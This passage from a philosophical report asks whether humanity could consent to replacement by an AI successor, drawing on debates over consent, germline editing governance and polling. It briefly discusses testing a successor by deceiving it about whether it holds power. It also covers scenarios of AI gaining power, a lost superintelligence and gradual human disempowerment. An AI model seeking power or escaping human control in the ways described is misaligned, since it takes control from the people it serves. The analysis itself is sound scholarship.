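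Giving people different numbers of votes doesn't solve this. Angell and Huseby discuss a rule in *The All Affected Principle* that gives more weight to the votes of people whom a decision affects more. The people whom a successor would kill would have very heavy votes, but there might be trillions of successors, each of which owed its whole existence to the result, and anyone who voted on their behalf could outvote the living. Another rule, from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to spread over many decisions as they choose. That might work well for a town council, but if one decision could put an end to all the later ones, most people would sensibly use all their voting power on it, and their votes would be equal again.

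Lagerspetz, in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that Goodin's wide reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of defining groups of voters. Ben Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, objects to the principle on more basic grounds. He argues that democracy is about people exercising their agency, so only agents can have a vote, and not everything with interests is an agent. Infants are not yet agents, and neither is a mind that exists only as a design.

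The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, would keep the all-affected principle but claims that it allows us to leave out people who live several generations from now, because we can't affect them. The non-identity problem gives his claim some support, if affecting people means making them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. But it would be odd for a principle about including affected people to let us ignore those who would live with our choice the longest.

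People can have influence without voting. Fung and Gray mention laws that require decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people's interests. A government could appoint a guardian to review how decisions affect future generations, human or otherwise, and she might well prevent some bad ones. But she couldn't consent on those generations' behalf, because they would never have authorised her to.

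### The successors themselves

The successor would have no more say in its creation than a baby has. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that this matters even for babies. She thinks hurting someone without their consent is easier to justify when it saves them from something worse than when it only gives them a bonus. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to pull him out of a burning car. But suppose a rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a nearby island and can't contact them, so he drops gold bars from an aeroplane, and one breaks an islander's arm. The islander is now a millionaire and may be glad of it, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man has wronged him and owes him compensation for the injury.

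She thinks that creating a person is more like dropping the gold. Nobody suffers before they exist, so creating them doesn't rescue them from anything, but it does impose pain, hard choices and eventually death. She also won't rely on hypothetical consent, since the person would have come to no harm if left uncreated and can't escape life without great hardship. She thinks parents take on a serious liability when they have children, though she stops short of saying that people should never have them.

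Parents have children without the children's consent, and we don't think this is wrong, so many people will think an argument that casts doubt on ordinary parenthood must be flawed. Bradley and Saad don't object to ordinary parenthood, but they give several reasons why creating an AI could be worse. They imagine a company called OpenMind, which uses brain scans from thousands of volunteers to build a whole brain emulation called Emma. OpenMind makes her to be useful, not to love her. It can foresee that it will hurt her, mostly not for her own benefit. It tests and corrects her for what she experiences as about ten million years before releasing her even to a limited group of customers. Raising children is also often an important part of a good human life, whereas a company doesn't have a life that creating Emma could improve.

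Unlike Emma, a worthy successor wouldn't be a servant. Its makers might want it to flourish for its own sake, as good parents want their children to, which removes some of these objections. But developing it would be much less like parenthood. To learn whether a successor would be safe with real power, engineers would probably have to deceive it about whether it already had that power, then alter or delete the versions that behaved badly. If those versions were conscious, they would bear the burdens of existing and never inherit anything. Making the final version very happy would do nothing for them. Bradley and Saad say that if you steal from someone, you can't make up for it with a generous gift to a stranger. The engineers could skip the tests, but that would put everyone else at risk.

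The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a different objection in *The Future of Human Nature*, a book about genetic enhancement that he presented as tentative. He thought that people must be able to see their lives as their own work, and must treat one another as equals in this respect. According to Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, Habermas believed that choosing someone's genes to suit your own intentions denies them the right to endorse or reject your project. A girl whose parents push her towards the piano can argue with them and give it up, but if they chose her genes to make her a pianist, they acted before she could argue, and she can't undo their choice. Habermas made an exception for preventing very serious diseases, because he thought we could safely assume that the child would agree.

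New Humanist's *getting better all the time* answers that people's decisions have always shaped the bodies, minds and circumstances of those who came after them, and that enhancement threatens our freedom no more than other such decisions do. McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, places Habermas in a line of critics that includes C. S. Lewis. He understands why their objections appeal to so many people but doesn't think they justify a ban on genetic enhancement.

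Critics have also accused Habermas of assuming that genes fix what we become. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, defends him, saying they misread his argument as one about empirical conditions and about means and ends. It does seem possible to resent being designed even if the design fails. A tone-deaf girl, for example, could still mind that her parents had tried to make her a pianist.

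Habermas's argument changes when the designed being is an AI. Parents can follow his advice by leaving their child's genes to chance, but an AI built from scratch has no natural inheritance to leave alone. Its engineers can only choose how much to specify, perhaps by fixing a few traits and letting the rest develop. A successor might also be able to rewrite its own mind, so its design would be less final than a child's genes, though it would begin rewriting with values its makers gave it. Habermas also worried that designed people couldn't stand as equals to their designers. A successor to humanity would be far more powerful than its designers, so they might be the ones with reason to worry about equality.

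### What a designed being's endorsement is worth

Engineers could answer Shiffrin and Habermas in a way that parents can't, by designing the successor to approve of its own design. It wouldn't resent its makers and, if asked, would say it was glad they had made it as it was.

Bradley and Saad discuss extreme examples that philosophers have used to test this idea. Steve Petersen imagines a machine called the Person-o-matic, which makes artificial people to order. He argues that it would be permissible to order people who want above all else to serve us. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument whose makers have given it a deep desire to plunge into the Sun while sending back data. Sun Probe knows who gave it this desire, is delighted about it, and regards its death as the free expression of its deepest values.

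Bradley and Saad find both cases ethically doubtful. They also point out that Emma couldn't approve from the start, because OpenMind can't write values into her directly and has to train them in. They call this a start-up problem. If the training creates her consent, she can't have consented to the training. Her consent also wouldn't be informed, since OpenMind has to deceive her to test her, and it might not last from one stage to the next, since her mind keeps changing.

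Even if engineers solved all these problems and built a successor that understood and approved of its history from its first moment, its approval would tell us very little about whether the design was good. If the engineers could have made a cruel or stupid successor that was just as pleased with itself, this one's approval is no evidence that they made the right one.

Human approval of human life may have a similar weakness. Natural selection favoured creatures that wanted to go on living, so perhaps it isn't surprising that most of us are glad to exist. We don't usually think this makes our gladness worthless. But engineers who built approval into a successor to answer a moral objection would be manufacturing evidence in their own favour, whereas natural selection involved no such motive. Human approval is also more credible because it isn't guaranteed. People resent their upbringing, reject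 their parents' values and sometimes wish that nobody had conceived them.

The successor's endorsement would count for more if the successor could have withheld it. Bradley and Saad think a being like Emma should have the chance to reflect on her values and change them, and that treatment she once accepted could become wrong if she came to reject it. So approval from a successor that could examine its design, find fault with it, and have its objections acted on would be better evidence than Sun Probe's approval. Engineers who wanted an honest answer would have to build a successor that might condemn them. They would also risk harm to humans, because a successor disposed to question its values might drop the ones that protected them.

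Built-in approval has some value for the successor, since a mind that is content with what it is will presumably have a better life than one that hates what it is. But even sincere approval covers only what people did to the successor. It can't excuse what the successor's arrival did to anyone else, just as a child raised in a stolen house can't forgive the theft on behalf of the owners.

### Whether anyone would have a complaint if everyone agreed

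Since so many of the affected parties can't give consent, a test that didn't depend on collecting it would help. T. M. Scanlon offered one in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, called contractualism, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. The test keeps the idea behind unanimity, that we must be able to justify our conduct to each person, but discards unreasonable vetoes, such as one from somebody holding out for a bribe. Somebody whom the plan would kill has a very strong objection.

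Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time and doesn't add them up. In his example, an accident in a television station leaves a technician, Jones, trapped and in severe pain while millions of people watch a football match. The station can free him only by cutting the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks it must do so however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering. By the same reasoning, small benefits to billions of people from a successor couldn't justify killing one unwilling person.

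Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applies this test to the end of humanity. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to people who already exist, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because people who never exist have no standpoint from which to object and civilisation isn't a person. If she is right, an extinction that didn't kill or distress anyone, perhaps because everyone had happily chosen not to have children, would wrong nobody.

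Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, disagree. They say that Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, who reached a similar conclusion, assume that merely possible people can't be harmed by not existing and so have no claim to exist. Beard and Kaczmarek think neither philosopher's moral theory requires this assumption. If possible people can have claims, the humans whom a successor would prevent from existing could object to its creation. But possible successors could then presumably object to never being built, and there may be far more of them.

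Even on Finneron-Burns's more restrictive view, it would be hard to arrange a succession that wronged nobody. More than a hundred million children are born each year, so a large part of humanity would be too young to consent even if every adult on Earth understood and accepted the plan. Their parents could consent for them, as they do to vaccinations, but a vaccination is for the child's own benefit, whereas the plan would commit her to living under a successor for the rest of her life.

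Some of the adults might also have accepted because everybody else had. If nine-tenths of people had merged with machines, employers might stop hiring the rest, and schools might stop teaching at a speed that unaltered children could follow. Each person who merged would have chosen freely, but together they would have made it very hard for the last person to refuse. That person's consent would be valid only if the others had made sure that people who refused could still live decent lives.

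The least objectionable succession would probably be very slow. People would voluntarily stop having children, wait until the youngest had grown up, and only then decide together to build an heir. They would live out their lives in comfort and leave the world to it. It is hard to see who would have a complaint. Someone might still think the end of humanity was a terrible loss, and Scanlon's theory doesn't rule that out, since it covers only what people owe to one another and not everything that matters.

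Even if nobody else had a complaint, the successor might. The islander in Shiffrin's example can seek compensation from the rich man who broke his arm, but if a successor objected to its design, the people responsible would no longer be there to compensate it.

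## Has a change to the species ever been made to wait for general agreement?

In 2015 an international committee, made up mostly of scientists, proposed that heritable genome editing should wait until society broadly agreed to it. This is a much smaller change than replacing humanity, which nobody has asked all of humanity to approve, but enough edits built up over the generations could turn people into a new kind of being.

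### The heritage of humanity

Governments claimed a common interest in human DNA before anyone could edit it precisely. The first article of UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) calls the genome, our full set of DNA, "the heritage of humanity", though only "in a symbolic sense". UNESCO's member states adopted it "unanimously and by acclamation", and the UN General Assembly endorsed it a year later.

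The states that adopted UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights could agree unanimously more easily because they committed themselves to little. They condemned the cloning of babies, but on changes to eggs, sperm and embryos they only asked UNESCO's bioethics committee to advise whether such changes could be contrary to human dignity. They also left unclear what follows from calling the genome humanity's symbolic heritage. The Holy See's *Observations on the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* notes that UNESCO's own explanation meant only that all humanity shares responsibility, and ruled out collective ownership. Collective ownership might have meant that nobody could alter the genome without everyone else's permission. The Vatican added that each person's genome also belongs to that person, who received it from her parents.

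A shared responsibility could justify rules about editing, but it doesn't obviously give a stranger in another country a say over a particular embryo. It also can't require people to keep the genome unchanged, since every child is born with dozens of mutations that neither parent had.

The lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed a stronger measure in *Protecting the Endangered Human*. They drafted a treaty under which countries would make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one whose DNA had been deliberately altered. They feared that editing could produce a new human species, and that genocide or slavery might follow. They thought only "a body that is representative of everyone on the planet" should decide to alter the species, and said in a footnote that the UN was the only candidate. Until such a body decided, they would keep the ban, so anyone who wanted to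 edit embryos would first have to get the law changed. The ban would have to be international because scientists can move to another country.

France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning babies. Hardly any government wanted cloned babies, but some would sign only if the treaty also banned cloning embryos for research. In November 2003, after two years of debate, a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). In 2005 the Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration because governments disagreed about how far a ban should go.

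### What "broad societal consensus" could mean

By 2015 scientists had CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place and makes editing much cheaper and more precise. A Chinese team had tried it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. In its closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organising committee said it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy from an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the problems of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

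The committee pointed out that edits would be hard to remove from the population and wouldn't stay within one country. It accepted each nation's authority to make its own rules, but asked the academies to set up a continuing international forum, whose members would include patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders and the general public. It didn't say how anyone would know when society had reached a consensus.

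Françoise Baylis, one of the committee's two bioethicists, tried to fill the gap in *‘Broad societal consensus’ on human germline editing*. She borrowed her model from the women who camped beside an army depot in New York State in 1983 to stop the deployment of nuclear missiles. Under their rules, a decision could stand even if some of them doubted it, provided that nobody felt misunderstood or denied a proper hearing. Everyone had a duty to speak up. A woman could block a decision only on principle, and if she had made her case and persuaded nobody, she was supposed to consider that she might be wrong and step back. But she didn't have to accept anything that would betray her moral integrity.

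Broad societal consensus requires less than unanimity, since people can let a decision stand while still disagreeing with it, but it requires more than outvoting them. Baylis (2017), in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, calls majority rule "ethically suspect" in this context and mentions a Navajo practice of discussing a matter until everyone agrees or the opponents no longer think it worthwhile to press their view. Silence alone doesn't count as agreement. Opponents who stop arguing after a long discussion have decided to let the matter go, but a farmer who has never heard of CRISPR hasn't decided anything.

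The women at the camp had come for the same purpose and could talk to one another. Most of humanity can't do that, and people want very different things on this subject. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Editing the Human Genome* (2020) objects that people who regard editing as eugenics could hardly drop their opposition without feeling compromised. If they kept opposing it, Baylis's rule would become a "naysayer's veto" that let them stop everyone else.

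A large majority, perhaps two-thirds, would be a more workable test, but the result would depend on what people were voting about. In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 72 per cent of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, but only 19 per cent thought it appropriate to do so to make the baby more intelligent. The 2015 committee sensibly asked for consensus about each proposed use, so agreement to cure a disease wouldn't count as agreement to enhancement. But somebody would still have to decide which conditions are serious diseases. In The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don’t Expect ‘Broad Societal Consensus’*, the bioethicist Carolyn Riley Chapman asks whether a raised risk of cancer in adulthood would qualify. She also notes that the same edit could bring one child up to a normal level and enhance another.

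Chapman doesn't think society will ever reach a consensus. Baylis replied that it had done so before, and cited the ban on cloning babies and the rule that researchers may not grow human embryos for more than 14 days. She added that consensus is always "fragile", and she was soon proved right. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took growing embryos past 14 days off its list of prohibited activities and allowed such experiments to be considered case by case. Researchers can stop an experiment if opinion changes, but people with edited genomes may already have passed the edits on to their children.

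### He Jiankui and the missing consensus

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Many critics accused him of violating an international consensus. In *Human Genome Editing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Baylis asked which consensus they meant.

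There was some political agreement against editing. Of 39 countries in a 2014 survey, 25 banned it by law and four more by guidelines, and the United States had in effect banned it by forbidding officials to review proposed trials. Scientists were more divided, with some wanting a moratorium and others a way forward. Nobody had seriously tried to find out whether society as a whole accepted a particular use of editing, which was the question the 2015 committee had raised. There was therefore no settled consensus for him to break when he went ahead.

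The scientific bodies had already begun to drop the condition. In 2017, fourteen months after the summit, a committee of the American academies concluded that clinical trials could go ahead for compelling medical reasons and under strict oversight, without waiting for society to agree. The organisers of the second summit issued the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) within days of He's announcement. Baylis also points out that it called for a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway", a route from the laboratory to the clinic, and didn't mention societal consensus. The heads of three academies then asked for a broad scientific consensus on how to proceed with editing, not on whether to proceed.

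Alta Charo, who co-chaired the 2017 committee, considered a global consensus "simply impossible" and asked whether people were supposed to reach it by polling or voting. Baylis suspected that scientists' real objection was to sharing power. Both may have been right. A condition that nobody knows how to meet is a poor guide for a regulator, but the scientists who abandoned it also gained more control over the decision.

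In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists, including Baylis, called in *Nature* for countries to voluntarily forbid edited pregnancies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it first announced its plan, consulted other countries, and had "broad societal consensus in the nation". National consensus was easier to imagine than worldwide agreement, but the 2015 committee had warned that edits would cross borders, and people in other countries could object to a plan but not stop it.

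One objection, raised in a 2019 Medical Xpress article, is that the moratorium itself should need societal consensus, since it would deprive people of possible treatments. There is a real asymmetry here, but the objection isn't decisive, because a five-year delay is easier to undo than an inherited edit.

While scientists debated editing, Britain had already allowed another heritable change without asking the rest of the world. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have a little DNA of their own, and a mother can pass on faults in it. Doctors can avoid this by combining the parents' main DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor, and any daughter will pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children. The House of Commons approved the technique in 2015 by 382 votes to 128. Without waiting for Britain, an American team had an embryo carried to term in Mexico to avoid breaking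 American law, and a clinic in Ukraine used a similar technique to treat infertility. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight British children. The change to human inheritance was small and probably benign, but Britain made it with only its own parliament's approval, and clinics in some other places made it without any parliament's approval.

### A global citizens' assembly

In *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing* (2020), Dryzek, Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues proposed a global assembly of at least 100 ordinary people to discuss genome editing. The organisers would choose them by lot, with quotas to ensure a spread of nationalities, religions, ages and incomes. Members would hear from experts and campaigners for a week or more, discuss the evidence in small groups and then all together, and write a report.

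Dryzek and colleagues compare this to a jury trial, where we trust ordinary people to weigh what both sides say. They argue that scientists know more about editing but have no special knowledge of the public interest, and that campaigners are often too committed to their side to reconsider. They also cite Ireland, where citizens' assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage helped change the law and the country's politics.

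But the Irish assemblies advised a state that could then hold a referendum. The global assembly's report would have no standing in international law, and its proposers hoped only that it would influence bodies such as the World Health Organization and encourage a wider debate. Nicol, one of the proposers, told Wellcome Connecting Science (*Wellcome Genome Campus Society and Ethics Research lead on a UK citizens*) that she didn't think the assembly's goal should be to settle whether to prohibit heritable editing. An assembly of 100 would have about one member for every 83 million people, and even if each came from a different country, at least 93 of the UN's 193 member states would have nobody there. People outside the assembly might find the report persuasive, but they wouldn't have authorised its members to agree to anything for them.

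National juries were supposed to come first. An Australian jury met in Canberra in June 2021 (*Genome editing*). In September 2022 most members of a British jury said there were circumstances in which the government should consider changing the law to allow the editing of embryos for serious genetic conditions. The jurors were all patients, carers or relatives of people with genetic disorders. There were 22 according to Involve's *(When) should we allow genome editing?* and 21 according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023). Their answer is good evidence of what well-informed people with experience of these diseases think, but not of what the British public thinks.

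The global assembly itself took much longer. Participedia's entry *Global Citizens' Assembly on Genome Editing* (2021), last updated in 2022, lists plans but no results. A later article, *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science*, still called the assembly "proposed, yet-to-be-implemented".

Dryzek (2025), in *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing*, has since concluded from experience with citizens' juries and assemblies that choosing members at random doesn't always produce a representative or fruitful discussion. He suggests recruiting some people with a stake in the outcome and including more people with unusual views than chance would provide. This would make minorities harder to overlook, as Baylis wanted, but the assembly would reflect the world's population less accurately.

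### A ban with an end date

The organisers of a third summit, in London in March 2023, said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". They considered public debate important for resolving whether anyone should ever use it, but didn't bring back the 2015 condition. In May 2025 three organisations that represent researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy, led by the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year international moratorium. A fixed term has the advantage of a clear end, but it will end whether or not people have agreed. Unless someone uses the time to ask them, they may be no closer to agreement in 2035.

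By the end of 2025, at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were already working towards editing embryos. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would first find out whether editing could be made safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates and that its backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman wrote in 2017 that we would be the first species to design our own descendants, and by 2025 he was backing work on both AI and embryo editing as ways to do it.

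Most governments remained opposed, at least on paper. In 2020, Baylis and three colleagues found that 75 of the 106 countries they reviewed prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted them. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021. The American restriction is a clause in an annual spending law and lapses if Congress doesn't renew it. These rules, along with doubts about safety, probably explain why so few people have followed He. People have mostly held off on editing embryos for pregnancy, but the laws could change and the safety doubts could be resolved without general agreement.

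### Whether the choice belongs to parents

Some philosophers think we shouldn't wait for general agreement. Couples don't need society's permission to have a baby, even if they both carry a gene for a serious disease, and we would find it outrageous to require it. On this view, a couple who want to remove the gene shouldn't need permission either, as long as the method is reasonably safe for the child.

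This view has considerable historical support. During the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them disabled or poor, under laws that elected legislatures passed and that were meant to improve the population. A government can impose a mistaken idea of a good human being on millions of people, whereas parents who choose badly affect one family.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" where parents could choose their children's genetic traits, within certain moral limits. He thought its great virtue was that it involved "no centralized decision fixing the future human type(s)". If parents wanted different things, their choices might make people more varied, and humanity could end up with many successors instead of one.

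But people can change a population without anyone deciding to. In South Korea in 1990, about 116 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a natural figure of around 105, because many couples used ultrasound scans and abortion to avoid having daughters. Each couple was deciding only about its own child. The ratio returned to normal over the next two decades as attitudes changed.

Genes could take longer to recover. Suppose that in each generation parents edited out one in twenty of the remaining copies of a gene variant, and nothing else changed how common it was. Most people in any generation might hardly notice, but after 14 generations, or about 400 years, fewer than half of the original copies would be left. If parents in many countries had the same preferences, they could remove a trait from the species without anyone ever having had the chance to vote on it.

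Baylis reports that some supporters of a moratorium fear a "bottom-up eugenics" of this kind, shaped by dominant economic, social and political forces. If employers favour tall people, for example, parents might edit their children to be taller. Once enough parents had done so, the edited children would have no advantage over one another, but any couple who held back would have a short child. Every couple might have preferred that nobody edit for height. Leaving the decision to parents protects them from a government's plans for the species, but it may produce a result they wouldn't have chosen together.

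### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can develop it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories range from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

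The two conditions closely resemble those of 2015, except that the word "consensus" now applies to the scientists. The public is asked only for "buy-in", which sounds weaker than consensus and is often what people seek once they have chosen a plan and want others to go along with it. The signatories don't say which public they mean, how strong its support must be or who would measure it. Given what happened to the 2015 condition, governments may eventually look only at the first condition if nobody can say what would satisfy the second.

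The statement also calls for public buy-in for superintelligence in general, whereas the 2015 condition applied to each proposed use. A woman might support building a superintelligence to cure her disease but refuse to be governed by it. Public buy-in for using it to cure disease wouldn't extend to letting it govern, though the same system might be able to do both.

Waiting might also need to work much better for AI than it has for gene editing. He Jiankui broke the rules, but only three children are known to have been born as a result, and the rest of the world had time to respond. If a company broke a ban on superintelligence and lost control of what it had built, other people might never get the chance to enforce the ban.

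### What polls can say about consent

Polls are the most obvious way to measure public support. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed about 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, 64 per cent thought developers should wait to build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or never build it. Only 5 per cent supported fast development with little regulation. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, another campaign group. Sixty per cent favoured banning the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87 per cent would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them.

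Both sponsors campaign against building superintelligence, so the wording matters. The American figure of 64 per cent combines people who would never accept superhuman AI with people who would accept it once it was safe. The second group might change sides after a convincing safety test.

Neither result measures how many people would accept being replaced. Someone could oppose superintelligence only because she fears an accident and still accept a kind and capable successor, while someone eager for new medicines could be appalled by the idea of a successor. A useful question would have to specify whether humans would die out, live on without power or gradually become the successors themselves, because people would probably answer these very differently. In a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, more people judged human extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster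 that left some survivors, when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term future.

A pollster can estimate a country's opinion to within about two percentage points from a well-chosen sample of 2,000 people. This makes polls good at showing that agreement is missing. If most Americans say they want AI companies to wait, a company can't honestly claim that the American public has agreed to a successor. But a poll couldn't establish that the public had agreed even if 90 per cent said yes, because the people in the sample would have spoken only for themselves, and hardly anyone else would have had the chance to refuse.

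Many of them might also have been thinking about the subject for the first time. Dryzek and colleagues say that the public's views on genome editing are mostly not well formed yet, because the subject is new and technical, and this is likely to be at least as true of succession. Pollsters could give people more information before asking, or ask again a year later to see whether their answers had changed. That would measure opinion more reliably, but telling a pollster that you like an idea doesn't give anybody permission to carry it out.

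## If humanity does not decide together, who or what decides?

A successor could arrive without anyone's permission. Richard Sutton, the AI researcher who compares machines to children, thinks that sooner or later one will. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
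2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton called these steps "clear and sure to happen" and concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is "sort of inevitable". He added that the result could be good or bad.

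### Whether succession is inevitable

The first step is true as a description, since humanity doesn't meet even the looser conditions for being a group agent. But Sutton needs a stronger claim, that people who share no point of view also can't stop one another from building a successor. Rivals have sometimes managed this kind of restraint. Scientists have mostly held off making babies from edited embryos, though no world authority forbids it. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every UN member has since joined.

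The ozone layer was a fairly easy case because manufacturers could switch to substitutes and one cheat could do only limited damage. In 2018 scientists discovered that somebody was secretly making one of the banned gases again, but the layer kept recovering. A single cheat might be enough to defeat an agreement on superintelligence.

The "eventually" in the second step could mean ten years or a thousand. Sutton may not need this step, because a company might build a superintelligence without understanding how intelligence works, just as people brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was.

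The third step depends on the first. Even if people know how to build a superintelligence, somebody has to decide to do it and pay for the computers, and everyone else has to let them. Competition between companies and countries makes this quite likely, but people could still choose otherwise.

The obvious evidence for the fourth step is that humans, rather than chimpanzees, run the planet. Within our species, the link between intelligence and power is weaker. For example, the physicists who built the atomic bomb didn't decide where to drop it. This is only mildly reassuring, because a superintelligence might be much further ahead of a president in intelligence than any physicist is.

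Sutton had discussed power with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google at a Toronto conference in 2023. Rifat writes in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Agüera y Arcas said history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This seems doubtful, since several other human species died out after ours spread, though researchers dispute how much our species contributed. Sutton answered that he wanted to avoid dominance. That is a decent hope, but it is in tension with his view that the most intelligent will inevitably gain power.

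Small doubts about each step add up. If each of the four steps were 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four held would be only 41 per cent.

Some people building AI are much surer than that. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that superintelligence was something "which we cannot stop at this point". He may well be right that he couldn't stop it by resigning. But if thousands of engineers each keep working because they think the others will, their belief helps make it unstoppable.

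Even if all four steps hold, they support a weaker conclusion than Sutton's. Disunity may rule out a permanent worldwide halt, because the halt would have to last in every country for as long as anyone was able to build a successor. But it doesn't show that partial restraint would fail. A ten-year delay could leave time to learn how to make a successor safe, even if someone eventually built one. A rule that covered only the few countries able to build a successor could affect which one the world got.

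Disunity is also a problem for people who want a worthy successor. If no point of view dominates, nobody can choose one design for humanity. Several companies and governments would build different systems, and the one that prevailed might do so more because of its owner's budget than because of anyone's idea of what deserves to last. Sutton's first step therefore counts against a designed successor about as much as it counts against a ban.

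### Making the change voluntary

Sutton doesn't want a single design. He told Patel that it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, because people want different futures and will end up in conflict. He would rather people worked towards their own local goals, such as looking after their families. *The future of AI*, his abstract for a talk, recommends "decentralized cooperation" instead of central control based on fear.

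Sutton also pointed out that most people have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons, or even over their own governments. He thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad, which makes him more open to change. Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that he would have wanted to know what kind before supporting it. Patel suggested that people could give AIs sound values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, without planning the whole future, much as parents teach a child to be honest without deciding that she will be president. Sutton asked whether there were universal values that everybody could agree on. Patel thought not, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

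Sutton agreed that teaching general principles was reasonable, and added that any change should be voluntary. That condition is attractive but hard to reconcile with inevitable succession, because people can't refuse something that will happen whatever they do.

He could answer that each step towards it might be voluntary. One woman gets a brain implant because she wants a better memory, and another lets an AI run her business because it makes more money. Neither forces anyone else to do the same. But free choices can add up to a result that nobody wanted, as they might if parents edited their children to be taller.

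### What competition might select

Nick Bostrom described how this could happen in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He argued that we cannot assume evolution, left alone, tends to produce things we would value.

Suppose people can upload their minds and make copies of themselves. Some uploads spend part of their time on music, jokes and friendship. Others only work, so they earn more and can pay for more copies. If the two groups start out equal in size, and the first grows by 2 per cent a year and the second by 3 per cent, the workers will outnumber the others by about 130 to one after 500 years. An upload who found this sad could keep playing the piano, but she would leave fewer copies than those who only worked.

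In Bostrom's other scenario, uploads find that standard software can do parts of their thinking more cheaply, so they hand over one mental function after another. Eventually, the economy might be immensely productive but have nobody conscious left to enjoy it.

Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a single unchallenged power that could set rules for everyone. It might tax minds that only work and subsidise those that also do other things, so that the latter wouldn't fall behind. Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government and a superintelligent machine, so it needn't be a dictator.

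The argument holds only if the things we value are a handicap. In the past they often weren't. Music and humour, for example, may have helped people attract partners or get along with one another. Bostrom accepts this but doubts that it would last, since advanced minds might have easier ways of proving their abilities than writing a sonnet. This seems possible, though nobody knows enough about such minds to be confident.

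A singleton with bad values could quickly destroy things people value that competition might take centuries to wear away, and no rival would be left to object. Whoever set up a singleton would need to decide which activities to protect, and people who disagree about what is worth passing on would disagree about that too. The argument for a singleton therefore gives them a reason to want one run by people like themselves.

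### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process that needs no uploads and could start with ordinary businesses. It argues that humans could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any AI plotting to take it.

They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems depend on people. Someone can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all want wages, and because she earns money herself by doing something useful. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

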